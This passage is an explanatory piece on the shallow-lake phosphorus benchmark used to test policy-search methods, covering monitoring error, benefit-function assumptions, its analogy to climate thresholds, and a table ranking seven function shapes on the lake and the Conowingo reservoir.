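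Monitoring a real lake is harder than reading X once a year. Carpenter and colleagues gave their managers measurements with errors and a forecasting model that might be wrong. They point out that a manager who believes removal is proportional to phosphorus will underestimate b and may therefore choose a lower target. The lower target offers only limited protection. In the standard lake at a level of 0.2, such a manager would estimate b at about 0.23 and expect a total inflow of 0.06 to raise the level to 0.26, but that inflow would tip the lake. Statistical warning signs, such as increasing variability, may not help much either, since O'Brien and colleagues found that most did no better than chance.

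In the benchmark, benefit is proportional to emissions, so a town loses as much by giving up its first tonne of phosphorus as its last. Real towns can usually start with cheap cuts, such as no longer using fertiliser that crops don't need. If benefit grew with the square root of emissions instead, a town that cut yearly emissions from 0.1 to 0.026 would lose 49 per cent of its benefit rather than 74 per cent. Clean water would look much less expensive, and a burst of emissions at the end of the century would be worth less. This would be one of the easiest improvements to make, because the search methods could handle it unchanged.

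### A stand-in for other problems

The usual defence of the lake problem is that it tests methods and so doesn't have to resemble Lake Mendota. This is largely right for comparisons of search algorithms, because whether an algorithm can find good policies near a sharp threshold doesn't depend on how many real lakes have one.

The lake problem may also describe other systems with thresholds, such as the climate, better than it describes real lakes. Managers of real lakes can learn from thousands of other lakes, but the benchmark's town has just one lake and can't undo a mistake. Climate policymakers are in much the same position, because abrupt climate change would be very costly, data on its thresholds are sparse, and there is no other climate to learn from.

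The large advantage of feedback rules over fixed schedules on the lake is a poor guide to their advantage in climate policy, because the climate takes decades to respond fully. In the model, the town sees the result of its emissions within a year, and feedback rules owe much of their success to this. When the town acted on readings three years old, one of the rules tested earlier failed to protect the lake.

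A test of methods is useful only if its results hold on larger problems. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues provide a direct check by testing the same seven function shapes on the lake and on the Conowingo reservoir. The reservoir problem has six objectives, and its rules depend on two inputs, the time of year and the amount of stored water. The table ranks the shapes by the study's mean scores, where 1 is the best.

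| Shape of function | Hypervolume, lake | Hypervolume, reservoir | ε-indicator, lake | ε-indicator, reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Modified squared exponential | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Inverse quadratic | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Inverse multiquadric | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The two orders are fairly similar when based on hypervolume, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). Chance alone would produce a match this close about once in 20 tries. The correlation is −0.07 when the orders are based on the ε-indicator, which detects gaps in the range of policies, so on that measure the lake order doesn't help predict the other.

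The size of the differences carries over to other problems even less well. The shapes were almost tied on the lake, but on the reservoir the best shape's hypervolume was almost five times the worst's. The two best shapes on the reservoir also still seemed to be improving late in a search of 250,000 trials, whereas most searches on the lake had levelled off within 100,000. A method that fails on the lake is unlikely to be a safe choice for a harder problem, but methods may tie on the lake only because it is too easy to separate them.
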